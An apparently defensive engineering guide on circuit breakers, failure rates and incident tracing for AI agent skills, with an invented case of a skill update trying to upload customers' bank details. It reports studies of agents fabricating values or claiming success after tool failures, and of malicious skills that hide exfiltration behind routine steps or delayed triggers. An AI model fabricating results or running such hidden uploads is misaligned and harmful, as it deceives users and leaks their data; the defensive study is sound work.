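If calls fail independently, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3.1% to 4.3%. This interval reflects only sampling error and applies only to Brady's agent. Conditions also kept changing, because Brady was still developing the system and used seven models.

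Failure rates vary across benchmarks. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking tasks, counts a call as failed if its output contains a Python error trace, a non-zero exit code or an explicit report of failure. That definition includes many errors that the model caused.

| Source | Setting | What failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brady | One deployed agent | Tool calls | 3.6% |
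| Datadog | Thousands of organisations | Requests to AI models | About 5% |
| *EmailBench* | Benchmark | Tool calls | 0.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.2% with GPT-5.4-R |
| *BankerToolBench* | Benchmark | Tool calls, by model | 2.3% to 12% |
| *BankerToolBench* | Benchmark | Tool calls, by type of tool | 0.3% for files, 11.0% for shell commands |

*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) sorts 833 reported faults from 473 GitHub repositories into 73 types. An operator could use the list to look for missing outcome classes, but not to estimate failure rates, because bug reports leave out the calls that worked. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026) recorded 21 failures on ten live servers. It doesn't give a failure rate either, because the researchers provoked the failures with invalid requests and avoided anything that might exhaust a quota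 or cause an outage.

Brady's 3.6% therefore suggests that a few failures per hundred calls is not unusual, but it is a poor basis for another agent's threshold because the overall rate depends heavily on how often the agent uses each skill. At the *BankerToolBench* rates, an agent that makes 90% of its calls to file tools and 10% to the shell would have a failure rate of 1.4%. Reversing the proportions would raise the rate to 9.9% without either tool becoming less reliable. Since each breaker covers one skill, the operator needs that skill's own rate, measured during normal use and again whenever the model changes.

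## Building the circuit breaker and setting its threshold

To build a circuit breaker, the operator must choose when it opens, how long it stays open, and what the skill must do before it closes again. Poor settings can switch off a working skill or leave a broken one running for weeks. The calculations below use the example of a skill that normally fails 3.6% of the time, the rate Brady measured across a whole agent. A fault then raises the skill's failure rate to 30%.

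### The algorithm

A closed breaker lets calls through, an open one blocks them, and a half-open one lets through a few trial calls to test whether the skill has recovered.

```text
before each call:
    if state is OPEN and now >= retry_at:
        state = HALF_OPEN; started = passed = failed = 0
    if state is OPEN, or state is HALF_OPEN and started = 10:
        refuse the call
    if state is HALF_OPEN:
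        started = started + 1
    run the skill

after each call that counts as a success or a failure:
    if state is CLOSED:
        record the outcome
        if recent outcomes meet the trip rule: open the breaker
    else if state is HALF_OPEN and this was a trial call:
        add 1 to passed or failed
        if failed = 2: open the breaker
        else if passed + failed = 10:
            state = CLOSED; forget old outcomes; cooldown = 1 minute

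to open the breaker:
    state = OPEN
    retry_at = now + cooldown
    cooldown = the smaller of 2 × cooldown and 1 hour
```

The cooldown gives a failing service time to recover. The limit on trial calls keeps a backlog of requests from overwhelming the service again. Microsoft gives this protection as a reason for the half-open state in its Azure guidance.

The cooldown doubles each time the trial calls fail. *Fault tolerance*, the documentation of a small agent runtime, describes a first wait of 10 seconds that doubles up to a limit of 120 seconds. In an hour-long outage, that schedule results in about 32 trial calls, compared with 360 for a fixed wait of 10 seconds.

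If a user cancels a trial call, it has neither passed nor failed, so the software must let another call take its place. Otherwise the breaker will wait forever for the missing result. Opening the breaker doesn't stop calls already running. According to Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker*, the documentation of a widely used Java library, 20 calls that arrive together at a closed breaker will all run. To avoid having 20 refunds in progress when a skill breaks, an operator needs a separate limit on simultaneous calls.

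### Three failures in a row

The simplest trip rule opens the breaker after several consecutive failures. If calls fail independently with probability p, the first failure takes 1/p calls on average. The next call also fails with probability p, and if it succeeds, the count starts over. The average wait for two failures in a row is therefore (1/p + 1)/p calls. The average wait for three in a row is found the same way, by adding one call to the wait for two and dividing the total by p.

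| Failures in a row | Average wait at 3.6% | Average wait at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0.036 = 28 calls | 1 / 0.3 = 3.3 calls |
| 2 | (27.8 + 1) / 0.036 = 799 calls | (3.3 + 1) / 0.3 = 14 calls |
| 3 | (799.4 + 1) / 0.036 = 22,233 calls | (14.4 + 1) / 0.3 = 51 calls |

The breaker trips falsely about once in 22,000 calls, but it takes about 51 calls to catch the fault, and about 15 of those fail. A limit of five failures in a row reduces false trips to about one in 17 million calls, but it takes about 586 calls to catch the fault. Counting consecutive failures detects a complete outage well but a partial one poorly, because every success resets the count.

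### Failures among the last 20 calls

A breaker can instead open when at least 5 of the last 20 calls have failed. If each call fails with probability p, the binomial formula gives the probability of exactly k failures in 20 calls as C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k calls fail. Adding the probabilities for 5 to 20 failures gives a 0.06% chance of at least 5 failures for the healthy skill and a 76% chance for the faulty one.

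Those chances are for a single set of 20 calls, but the breaker checks after every call. It can trip when a call fails and at least 4 of the previous 19 also failed. For the healthy skill, this happens about once in 6,600 calls. These cases tend to cluster, so the breaker trips falsely about once in 8,600 calls. It catches the fault after about 17 calls.

Many libraries express this rule as a failure percentage, which requires a minimum number of calls. Otherwise, a skill that fails on its first call has a failure rate of 100%, and the breaker opens. But if the minimum is 20, a new breaker lets 20 calls fail in a complete outage before it opens. Opening the breaker after five failures avoids both problems.

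The window can also cover a period of time, such as the last minute. Old failures then expire, whereas the last 20 calls to a rarely used skill may stretch back a week. But the amount of data then depends on traffic, so the same rule may work well at noon and have almost no data at night. Agents call most skills far less often than web servers call each other, so a window based on the number of calls usually suits agents better.

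### A cumulative-sum test

A cumulative-sum test keeps a running score that rises with each failure and falls with each success, but never goes below zero. The breaker opens when the score reaches a threshold. The size of each step depends on how much more likely the outcome is from a faulty skill than from a healthy one:

- a failure adds ln(0.30 / 0.036) = 2.12;
- a success subtracts 0.32, because ln(0.70 / 0.964) = −0.32.

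For a healthy skill, the score tends to fall by 0.23 per call, so it stays near zero. For the faulty skill, it rises by 0.3 × 2.12 − 0.7 × 0.32 = 0.41 per call on average. With a threshold of 10, the breaker trips after roughly 25 calls (10 / 0.41).

The threshold also limits how often the breaker trips falsely. At a score of 10, the recent outcomes are e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely under the faulty rate as under the healthy rate. A healthy skill produces evidence that strong so rarely that false trips are at least 22,000 calls apart on average, and probably much further.

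| Trip rule | Calls between false trips | Calls to catch the 30% fault | Failed calls before it catches a complete outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in a row | 22,000 | 51 | 3 |
| 5 in a row | 17 million | 586 | 5 |
| 5 of the last 20 | 8,600 | 17 | 5 |
| 6 of the last 20 | 75,000 | 22 | 6 |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 10 | At least 22,000 | 25 | 5 |

A threshold of six failures out of the last 20 looks like a good starting point for this skill. It causes far fewer false trips than AlexClaw's rule of three consecutive failures, catches the partial fault more than twice as fast, and is easy to explain to whoever gets the alert. It also catches a skill that repeatedly fails twice and then succeeds, which AlexClaw's rule would never do.

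The cumulative-sum test is harder to explain, and the operator must decide in advance how bad a fault to look for. With these steps, the score rises on average only if the skill fails more than about 13% of the time, so a fault that raised the failure rate from 3.6% to 10% could go unnoticed for a very long time.

### When failures come in clusters

All of these figures assume that calls fail independently. Real failures often cluster, because a short network problem affects several calls and an agent may retry the same bad request.

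Suppose the skill's overall failure rate is still 3.6%, but a call that immediately follows a failure has a 50% chance of failing. Half of the failures then start a new cluster, so a cluster starts on 1.8% of calls. A quarter of clusters reach three failures, so the breaker opens on about 0.45% of calls, or once in 220. That is about 100 times the rate calculated for independent failures, even though the overall failure rate is the same.

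If failures cluster because of retries, the breaker can wait for failures from several different requests before it opens. If they cluster because of brief network problems, the operator can allow more failures before the breaker opens. The operator needs the skill's records to choose between these options, because the cause of the clustering can't be worked out from a failure rate.

### Thirty skills, and one that runs once a day

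Suppose an agent has 30 skills, each called 100 times a day with a 3.6% failure rate. If a skill's breaker trips after three failures in a row, the agent has a false trip about once a week, although any one skill has one only about every seven months. If it trips after five failures in the last 20 calls, the agent has a false trip about every three days.

An operator who will accept one false trip a quarter needs about 270,000 calls between false trips. The cumulative-sum test is easy to set because its threshold is the natural logarithm of 270,000, which is 12.5. At that threshold, the test would catch the fault in about 30 calls.

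The skills fail at different rates. *BankerToolBench* measured an 11% failure rate for shell commands, and at that rate three failures in a row would happen about once in 840 calls. A threshold that suits the customer-lookup skill could switch off the shell every eight or nine days for no reason.

If a skill runs only once a day, however, a breaker takes too long to trip. A rule of three failures in a row would take about 51 days to catch the 30% fault, and a rule of five failures in the last 20 calls would take about 17. The breaker also protects very little, since it can block only one call a day. Alerting the operator to every failure might work better. At the normal failure rate of 3.6%, that would mean about one unnecessary alert a month.

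### Library defaults

The defaults in common libraries suit busy web services, whose failures are usually total. By default, Resilience4j opens a breaker when at least 50% of the last 100 calls have failed, and the breaker cannot open until 100 calls have been recorded. After 60 seconds, the breaker allows 10 trial calls and closes if fewer than half fail.

With those settings, the breaker would almost never trip on the 30% fault, because the chance that at least 50 of any 100 calls fail is about 1 in 45,000. It would trip during a complete outage, but only after about 48 failed calls. A web service handling 1,000 requests a second reaches that count in a twentieth of a second, whereas a skill with 100 calls a day takes nearly 12 hours.

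Hystrix, an older library from Netflix, opened a breaker by default if more than half of the calls in a 10-second window failed and the window contained at least about 20 calls, according to Spring Cloud's *Circuit Breaker*. An agent would have to call a skill more than 170,000 times a day to reach that minimum consistently. Changing only the percentage didn't help, because the minimum still applied, as Jacobs (2015) pointed out in *Understanding metrics and circuit breaker configuration properties*, a thread on the Hystrix mailing list.

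Resilience4j counts every exception as a failure by default, so bad arguments from the model would count against the skill. If the operator lists which exceptions count as failures, the library treats all others as successes. The operator can instead add the exceptions caused by bad arguments to the ignore list, and the library then counts them as neither failures nor successes.

A third default to check is the limit on slow calls. Resilience4j can open a breaker when calls take too long, even if they succeed, but by default it does so only if every recorded call takes more than 60 seconds.

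### Trial calls

A breaker that closes too easily will keep putting a faulty skill back into use. *CircuitBreaker (faulttolerance) Configuration*, from the documentation for Helidon, another Java library, lists a default of one successful call to close the breaker. A skill that fails 30% of the time would pass that test 70% of the time.

| Condition for closing | Healthy skill passes | Faulty skill passes |
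|---|---|---|
| 1 success | 96% | 70% |
| 2 successes in a row | 93% | 49% |
| 10 calls, fewer than half fail | Over 99% | 85% |
| 10 calls, at most one fails | 95% | 15% |

Ten trial calls are useful only if the condition for closing the breaker is strict. By default, Resilience4j allows 10 trial calls but applies the same 50% failure threshold that opens the breaker, so it lets a faulty skill back into use more often than a single trial call would. The pseudocode above allows one failure in 10.

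Trial calls are risky when the skill changes something. If the breaker opened because refunds were timing out, retrying one as a trial call could pay the customer twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a wrapper that checks whether the action took effect before retrying it. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, count a retry after a timeout as justified only if there is proof the first call never ran or an idempotency key guarantees the action can't run twice.

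The software should attach that key itself. In the same tests, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a second key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key".

A harmless trial call, such as looking up an existing refund, avoids creating duplicates, but it may succeed even when the payment service can't issue new refunds. The operator could start with lookups and then allow one real refund, which a person or separate code checks before the breaker closes.

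### What the agent does while a skill is off

When a breaker is open, the agent can skip the step, halt the task or use another skill. Skipping suits optional steps, such as adding a weather forecast to a daily report. If later steps depend on the missing result, the agent should halt, because it would otherwise have to guess. For example, an agent that can't look up a customer's balance shouldn't decide on a refund.

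When a skill fails, software can keep the task going by choosing a replacement without a model. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that represents possible tool sequences as paths through a graph. When a tool fails, the system gives it infinite weight and finds the remaining path with the lowest total weight. It calls the model only if no path is left.

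This is fast, but the lowest-cost remaining route may be a bad one. A replacement may have wider permissions, older data or a higher price per call, or it may depend on the same service that just failed. The operator should therefore approve each replacement in advance and send it through the same permission checks. The transcript should record the switch so that a reader can see why a figure came from a different source.

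### What to tell the agent

When the breaker refuses a call, the model receives a message and decides what to do next. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares three agent frameworks, all of which leave retries to the model. Their loops can run for 25 to 40 steps before a limit stops them, so an unclear message can waste many calls.

A useful refusal might look like this:

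```json
{
  "status": "error",
  "code": "circuit_open",
  "skill": "customer_lookup",
  "executed": false,
  "retry_after_seconds": 240,
  "guidance": "This call did not run. Do not call this skill again in this task. Tell the user which step is missing and why."
}
```

The `executed` field distinguishes the refusal from a timeout, after which the action may have happened. The retry time is for the software, which can put the task aside and resume it later, because a model in a loop can't do this and may just call again.

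The wording and position of the guidance both matter. *Same Error, Different Recovery* gives models a different sentence for each kind of error. For a temporary failure, the sentence is that the same call is expected to succeed on a retry. An open breaker is also temporary, but that sentence would lead the model to immediately retry a skill that is still off. Until the cooldown ends, the paper's guidance for unrecoverable errors, to stop and tell the user, fits better.

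The researchers also left the failed call and its error in place and added a user message that repeated the error with the guidance. On the explicit errors in ToolMaze, this raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The added message made no measurable difference on another benchmark, so operators should test it with their own model.

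An open breaker should always return an error status. Web developers often have a breaker return a default value, such as an empty list, so that the rest of the page still loads, but an agent may mistake the empty list for a real answer. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked a model for values that it could get only from a tool, then made the tool fail. When the tool returned an error, none of the model's answers were dishonest. When it reported success but returned an empty result, 8.1% were dishonest, and when it returned a redacted value, 45.3% were. The dishonest answers included invented values and false explanations, such as a claim that the model had no access to account balances.

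Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87% overall by requiring the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `FAILED` before each answer. Most of the tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, so the rates may differ for newer models. The status line is still useful because software can compare it with the breaker's own record. If the breaker refused the call and the model writes `OK`, the software can hold back the answer.

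The agent's general instructions should cover failures too. In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues told the agent not to report a step as completed unless it had called the right tool and received a result. Without such a rule, a tool can fail and the agent can then claim success without evidence, which Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe in *Failure-Transparent Agents* as failing twice. A second model can check for this. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a monitor that compared the agent's work with the tools' outputs made invented answers less common.

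### When a breaker makes a failure worse

Opening a breaker on the 30% fault blocks seven calls that would have succeeded for every three that would have failed. That makes sense only if a failed call does more than about twice as much harm as a successful call does good. That condition probably holds for refunds sent to the wrong account, but not for a search that returns an error quickly.

Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects more generally in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that breakers "are designed to turn partial failures into complete failures". He points out that large systems are built to fail in parts. His example is a database that stores customers with names from A to H on one machine, I to R on another and S to Z on a third. If the first machine is overloaded, requests for customers from A to H fail while the rest succeed. A breaker around the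 whole database either opens and cuts off the other customers too, or stays closed and does nothing.

The objection applies strongly to agents, because one skill often reaches many unrelated systems. If a skill that fetches web pages has a limit of three failures in a row, a single dead website can trip the breaker and block access to every other site. The operator can give each destination its own breaker, but then each breaker handles fewer calls and takes longer to detect a fault. For page fetching, a reasonable compromise is a breaker for each heavily used site, plus one for the whole skill that opens only when several different sites fail.

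Another option is to block only retries. First attempts continue, so Jane and Tracy still get answers, and the failing machine doesn't have to handle several copies of every request. Brooker compared this with a token bucket, in which each successful call adds a fraction of a token and each retry uses a whole one. If each success adds a tenth of a token and 30 of 100 first attempts fail, the bucket gains enough tokens for about seven retries.

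Brooker's (2022) simulation in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* also showed a problem with small samples. With 100 clients that each kept their own count, breakers started to open at around half the expected failure rate. Dividing the same traffic among more clients made this worse. An operator who runs many copies of an agent may see the same effect, and could avoid it by having all the copies share one breaker per skill, though this would add complexity.

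Blocking only retries seems best for skills that read information. For skills that send money or delete data, a full breaker is safer because even a first attempt can do damage.

### When a shared service fails

If 12 skills depend on the same model provider and it goes down, all 12 breakers will soon open. The operator gets 12 alerts for one problem, and replacement skills that use the provider fail too. When the cooldowns end at about the same time, 12 breakers with 10 trial calls each can send 120 calls to a service that has just recovered.

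A separate breaker around the shared service solves most of this. While that breaker is open, the software refuses calls that need the service and doesn't count them as failures of the individual skills. *Fault tolerance* describes this arrangement with one breaker for each model provider. Adding a random delay to each cooldown also spreads out the trial calls.

Slack had a related problem with its internal software-testing systems, where adding capacity to one service led to failures in another. Its engineers put breakers in the service that schedules the work, so it could postpone or drop requests before they reached an overloaded system. An agent's operator can do the same with low-priority tasks, such as overnight reports, when a provider is overloaded.

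### A skill that should stay off

Automatic recovery is wrong for a skill that someone switched off deliberately. Suppose an operator finds that a mail skill has been sending customers each other's invoices, and opens its breaker by hand. A minute later the cooldown ends and trial calls start. The mail server accepts every message, so the trial calls all succeed, the breaker closes, and the skill resumes sending invoices to the wrong people.

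Resilience4j has a state for this, `FORCED_OPEN`, which refuses all calls until someone changes the state. It records no metrics while in that state, so the operator needs another way to count the blocked calls. *Fault tolerance* lists a `trip()` command that opens a breaker from outside, but doesn't describe a way to keep it open permanently, so the normal cooldown may still apply.

A rule in the policy engine is a better way to keep a skill off than forcing the breaker open. The rule doesn't expire, every refusal appears in the audit log, and it survives a restart. Resilience4j keeps its breakers in memory by default, so a breaker's forced state would probably be lost when the program restarts. The operator should also use a policy rule for expired credentials if failed trial calls could lock the account.

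### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026, and *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* presents it as open-source security software for running agents. Its circuit breakers are in a package called Agent SRE (short for "site reliability engineering"), which Microsoft's *Agent SRE* describes as a public preview that may still change.

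The documentation covers two breakers. The one in Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification, isolates a whole agent instead of a single skill. A table gives its default threshold as five consecutive failures, but under the detailed rules, each failure adds one to a count and each success subtracts one instead of resetting it. At a 30% failure rate, the count takes about 286 calls on average to rise from 0 to 5, compared with 586 to get five failures in a row.

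Using one breaker per agent can also hide a broken skill. Suppose a skill fails every time but accounts for only a tenth of the agent's calls, and calls to the other skills fail 3.6% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 13%, and if the calls come in random order, the breaker takes about 19,000 calls to open. When it opens, it also stops the healthy skills. An operator would need a separate breaker for each skill to avoid this.

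The specification defines a half-open state, but the preview never enters it, so a person has to close the breaker. This prevents a dangerous agent from restarting by itself, but a network failure at night can leave a harmless agent off until morning.

The other breaker, in Microsoft's *Agent Reliability Engineering*, does recover automatically. The tutorial's first example opens it after three failures and tests recovery with one call 30 seconds later. When the breaker refuses a call, it returns the time to wait before trying again. Because both breakers are in the same package, an operator should check which one the code imports.

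Agent SRE can also open a breaker when an agent uses up its error budget, the share of failures that its reliability target allows. The published rules for this need checking before use. The specification treats a budget as exhausted when consumption reaches the total. In the tutorial's example, the total is 0.005 and five failures consume 5.0, so taken literally, a single failure would exhaust the budget. The formula for how fast an agent uses its budget also looks wrong. An agent that fails exactly 0.5% of the time against a 30-day budget of 0.5% should get a rate of 1, but the formula gives 2,592,000, the number of seconds in 30 days.

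The tutorial has a similar problem with spending limits. When an agent has spent 95% of its daily limit, the sample code records one failure, with a comment that this trips the breaker. But the breaker has a threshold of five failures, so one would normally leave it closed.

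## Tracing an alert to the component at fault

From an alert, the operator learns which skill's denials or failures rose. The cause may lie elsewhere, for example in the service behind the skill, the policy, the model, or a web page that the model read an hour earlier. The investigation has seven steps:

1. Contain the damage.
2. Preserve the records.
3. Find the first abnormal event.
4. Compare the versions in use before and after it.
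5. Replay the suspect calls in isolation.
6. Decide what to withdraw or repair.
7. Restore service and check that the problem has gone.

### Contain and preserve

If the trouble seems confined to one skill, a policy rule that refuses every call to it is usually enough, and the agent can keep doing its other work. If an attacker may control the agent itself, the operator has to stop more than that skill. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine (2026) recommends having a tested procedure to halt the agent, revoke its credentials and cancel queued actions. Queued actions are easy to forget, but a refund scheduled for the evening will still go out if the agent that requested it stops at noon. Stolen keys also keep working after the agent stops, so the operator should replace every key that the suspect component could have read.

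Before restarting anything, the operator should copy the audit log, transcripts, skill outcomes and breaker history to storage that the agent can't reach. The copy should include the skill's own files, because a public registry may delete them. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills in an April snapshot of ClawHub, a large registry. By mid-July, only 23 were still identifiable there.

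Intermediate files are worth keeping too. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of faulty code repairs in which judges agreed least about the origin of the error when the record held only the final file.

### Find where it started

Most alerts need several denials or failures, so the first abnormal event usually comes well before the alert, and it may also come before the first visible error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the "decisive error step", the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In its example, one agent retrieves film rankings at step 12, another misreads a ranking at step 16, and step 19 gives the number of shared films as five instead of six. The decisive error is at step 16, but someone who read only the output would blame step 19, and someone who distrusts web pages might blame step 12, although the retrieved table was correct.

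Next, the operator lists what changed shortly before the first abnormal event, including any changes to the skill, the policy, the model, its instructions or credentials. A skill update is suspect even if the operator reviewed the skill when installing it. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) identifies updates as one way hostile code can enter an agent.

If several things changed at once, the operator needs a comparison in which only one of them differs. Other skills running on the new model can show whether the model change had a general effect, but a second agent with the new model and the old skill is a better comparison.

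### Replay, decide and restore

A replay, like a trial call, could pay a customer twice, so it should use fake credentials and stand-ins for real services. The operator changes one component at a time and checks whether the problem persists.

The operator can also test whether the task needs a suspicious action by removing the action and rerunning the skill, as *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does. *SkillScope* treats the action as excessive if the user's request didn't authorize it or if the task still succeeds without it.

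A clean replay is weak evidence that a skill is safe. If a fault appears in 30% of runs, a single replay has a 70% chance of missing it, and the operator needs nine replays to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5%. A hostile skill may also wait for a trigger. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated containers with a 60-second limit. They then reviewed 413 of the skills that those runs hadn't confirmed as malicious and found that 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't fired in time.

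The operator needs more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. A strong suspicion is enough to return to an earlier version of a skill, because an unnecessary rollback does little harm. Relaxing a policy rule requires more evidence, since a mistake would let harmful actions through.

Restoring the agent's files doesn't recall an email or remove what the agent wrote to memory. Some state can also remain on the server that runs the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit in which leftovers from abandoned work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the server's cache fixed every case. The operator should clear that state, start a new session and repeat the test that exposed the fault. *AgentCheck* (2026) presents a tool that lets developers replay a fault on their own agent, apply a fix and check whether the failure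 has gone.

### Four combinations of denials and failures

Comparing the two signals narrows the list of suspects:

| Denials | Failures | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | A skill update that needs new access and breaks without it; a policy change that blocks something the skill needs; a model change that makes requests worse in several ways |
| Normal | Up | An outage; an expired credential; a faulty skill update |
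| Up | Normal | A stricter policy; a model change; hostile content; an update or compromised skill that asks for more access but works without it |
| Normal | Normal | No problem; wrong results that look like successes; hostile content or a compromised skill that stays within its permissions |

When denials and skill errors both rise, the operator should first check whether the software is also counting denials as skill errors, as AlexClaw may. If the refused calls and the failed calls have the same `call_id` values, there is probably only one problem.

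Each suspect needs a further record to confirm it:

| Suspect | Record to check | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Known-answer tests, and other skills that use the same service | They fail at the same time |
| Changed policy | `rule` and `policy_version` | The new version refuses requests that the old one allowed |
| Bad skill update | `skill_version` and the changed files | The old version works under the same model and policy |
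| Model change | The model named in the transcript | Several skills change together, or more requests have bad arguments |
| Hostile content | What the agent read before the first odd request | The request contains an address or command from that content |
| Compromised skill | Network log and the skill's files | The skill contacts addresses that its documentation doesn't mention |

A bad update and a compromised skill are the hardest to tell apart, because either can start with a new version that requests an undeclared permission. Such a request is weak evidence of malice. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 public skills. Only 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those understated what their files could do. In the format these skills use, declaring a tool lets the agent use it without asking the user, but omitting a tool doesn't block it. Skill authors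 therefore have little reason to keep the list accurate.

### An invented case

The company, skill and figures in this case are invented. An accounts department has an agent with a skill called `invoice_export`, which turns invoices into spreadsheets. The skill declares `files:read` and `files:write`. On 5 October the operator installs a new model at 05:30 and a new version of the skill at 06:00. The next morning, a daily query raises an alert about denials. The skill's breaker has stayed closed.

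The operator blocks the new version with a policy rule, saves the records and the skill's files, and puts the relevant log lines in order of time:

```text
10-05 05:30:00  deploy   model            m12 -> m13
10-05 06:00:00  deploy   invoice_export   1.4.0 -> 1.5.0
10-05 07:12:40  allow    c-501  files:read    inbox/8841.pdf
10-05 07:12:41  deny     c-501  http:send     docs-sync.example  not_declared
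10-05 07:12:42  allow    c-501  files:write   exports/8841.xlsx
10-05 07:12:42  outcome  c-501  success
10-05 07:40:16  deny     c-517  http:send     rates.example      not_declared
10-05 07:40:17  outcome  c-517  success
10-05 08:05:33  outcome  c-530  timeout
10-05 09:21:08  deny     c-562  http:send     docs-sync.example  not_declared
10-06 06:00:00  alert    invoice_export   denial rate 3.5%, was 0.5%
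```

The first abnormal event is the denial at 07:12:41, nearly 23 hours before the alert. Call `c-501` still succeeded, because the skill ignored the refusal and finished the spreadsheet. The counts fit that pattern:

| | Six days before the update | One day after |
|---|---|---|
| `invoice_export` calls | 2,400 | 400 |
| Calls refused `http:send` | 12 (0.5%) | 14 (3.5%) |
| Failed calls | 84 (3.5%) | 15 (3.75%) |
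| Calls to the other five skills | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| Of those, calls with a denial | 60 (0.5%) | 11 (0.55%) |

To check whether the rise in denials could be chance, the operator counts how many of the 26 refused calls across both periods fell on the day after the update. That day had 400 of the skill's 2,800 calls, or one seventh, so about four of the refused calls should fall on it if the update made no difference. The actual number was 14. Under the binomial distribution, the probability of 14 or more is about 1 in 390,000. Even if the operator ran this test on 30 skills every day for a year, the probability of getting at least one such result by chance would be about 3%.

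The calculation assumes that the refused calls are independent. The operator checks the transcripts and finds 14 different invoices in 14 separate runs, so retries don't explain the rise. The failure rate is unremarkable, because at the old rate the operator would expect 14 failures, and chance alone would produce 15 or more about 43% of the time.

The new model could still be the cause, because it was introduced half an hour before the skill update. The other five skills ran under the same model and their denial rate hardly changed, so the model is unlikely to have affected skills in general, but it might have started using this one skill differently.

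The destinations are more informative. All 12 refusals before the update were for `rates.example`, an exchange-rate service that the skill uses for foreign invoices but that its author never declared. After the update, two refusals were for the same service and the other 12 were for `docs-sync.example`, which the old version had never contacted. The invoices involved in those 12 refusals all included a customer's bank details.

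The operator then makes up 12 invoices with false bank details and runs them in an isolated copy, with a dummy server in place of `docs-sync.example`. With both the old and new models, version 1.5.0 tries to upload all 12 invoices, while version 1.4.0 uploads none. The made-up invoices contain no hidden instructions, so hostile content isn't the cause. The changed files include a new "backup" step that sends such invoices to the outside server.

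Zhao and colleagues describe a similar skill, `pptx_skill`. It edits a presentation as described, then requires the agent to run a backup script that uploads the file to a fixed outside server. The instructions look routine by themselves, and many harmless scripts upload files, so the danger is apparent only when someone reads the instructions and the script together.

The operator withdraws version 1.5.0 because nobody had agreed to send customers' bank details to the backup server. Its author may have meant the backup as a convenience. The operator can't tell from the files, but would withdraw the version either way. The policy engine refused all 12 uploads, and the network log shows no other connection to the server, so the data probably didn't leave the company. The operator reinstates version 1.4.0 and reports the update to the registry. A narrow rule that permits the exchange-rate lookup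 also stops the old false denials, which makes the next real rise in denials easier to see.

If the operator had earlier given the skill general permission to send data, the policy engine would have approved all 12 uploads, and the number of denials and failures would not have risen.

### Software that looks for the faulty step

Reading transcripts takes time, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Each run is labeled with the agent and step responsible for the failure.

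Deng and colleagues have the best results found for 2026. Their method uses a model to map which steps relied on earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each possible error came from and what it affected, and chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have prevented the failure.

| Best result | Benchmark | Correct agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
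| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | Who&When Pro, text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The gain on the original benchmark is large, but the best method still picks the wrong step almost half the time. It also helps less if the operator only needs the error's approximate location. In Deng and colleagues' tests, a model that read the whole log came within three steps of the error in 61% to 73% of runs, compared with 69% to 72% for their own method. An operator who plans to read the surrounding steps could reasonably start with the simpler whole-log method.

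The higher scores on Who&When Pro probably reflect easier cases. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. This makes the labels reliable but can leave clues to where the error is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one group of runs the agent wrote no reasoning after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. Deng and colleagues' sample includes runs from that group. Simply reading the whole log also identified the exact step in about 70% of their Pro runs, compared with at most 18% on the original benchmark.

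An answer marked wrong on these benchmarks may still be defensible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that real failures often have several reasonable explanations, and that scoring against a single correct label makes models look worse than they are. However, the Who&When benchmarks contain only failed runs, so they don't test whether a method can recognise a false alarm.

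Better records may improve tracing more than a better tracing method would. In Shah and Kathrotia's 120 faulty test runs, tracing from a log of tool calls alone found the right step in 16.7% of cases, while tracing from their full records found it in 98.3%. Removing the links that show where each piece of content came from lowered accuracy to 48.3%. As with their detection figures, the gap is probably smaller in ordinary use. The links are still worth recording, because without them neither software nor a person can easily tell which web page led to a payment.

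### How common malicious skills are

Published rates of malicious skills range from 0.16% to more than 30%, largely because the studies count different things. Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two registries and confirmed 157 as malicious, each after a test run and review by two people. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 of 66,157, or 0.95%. In contrast, *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) reports that automatic labels and other platform signals mark over 30% of the ClawHub skills in its dataset as suspicious or malicious.

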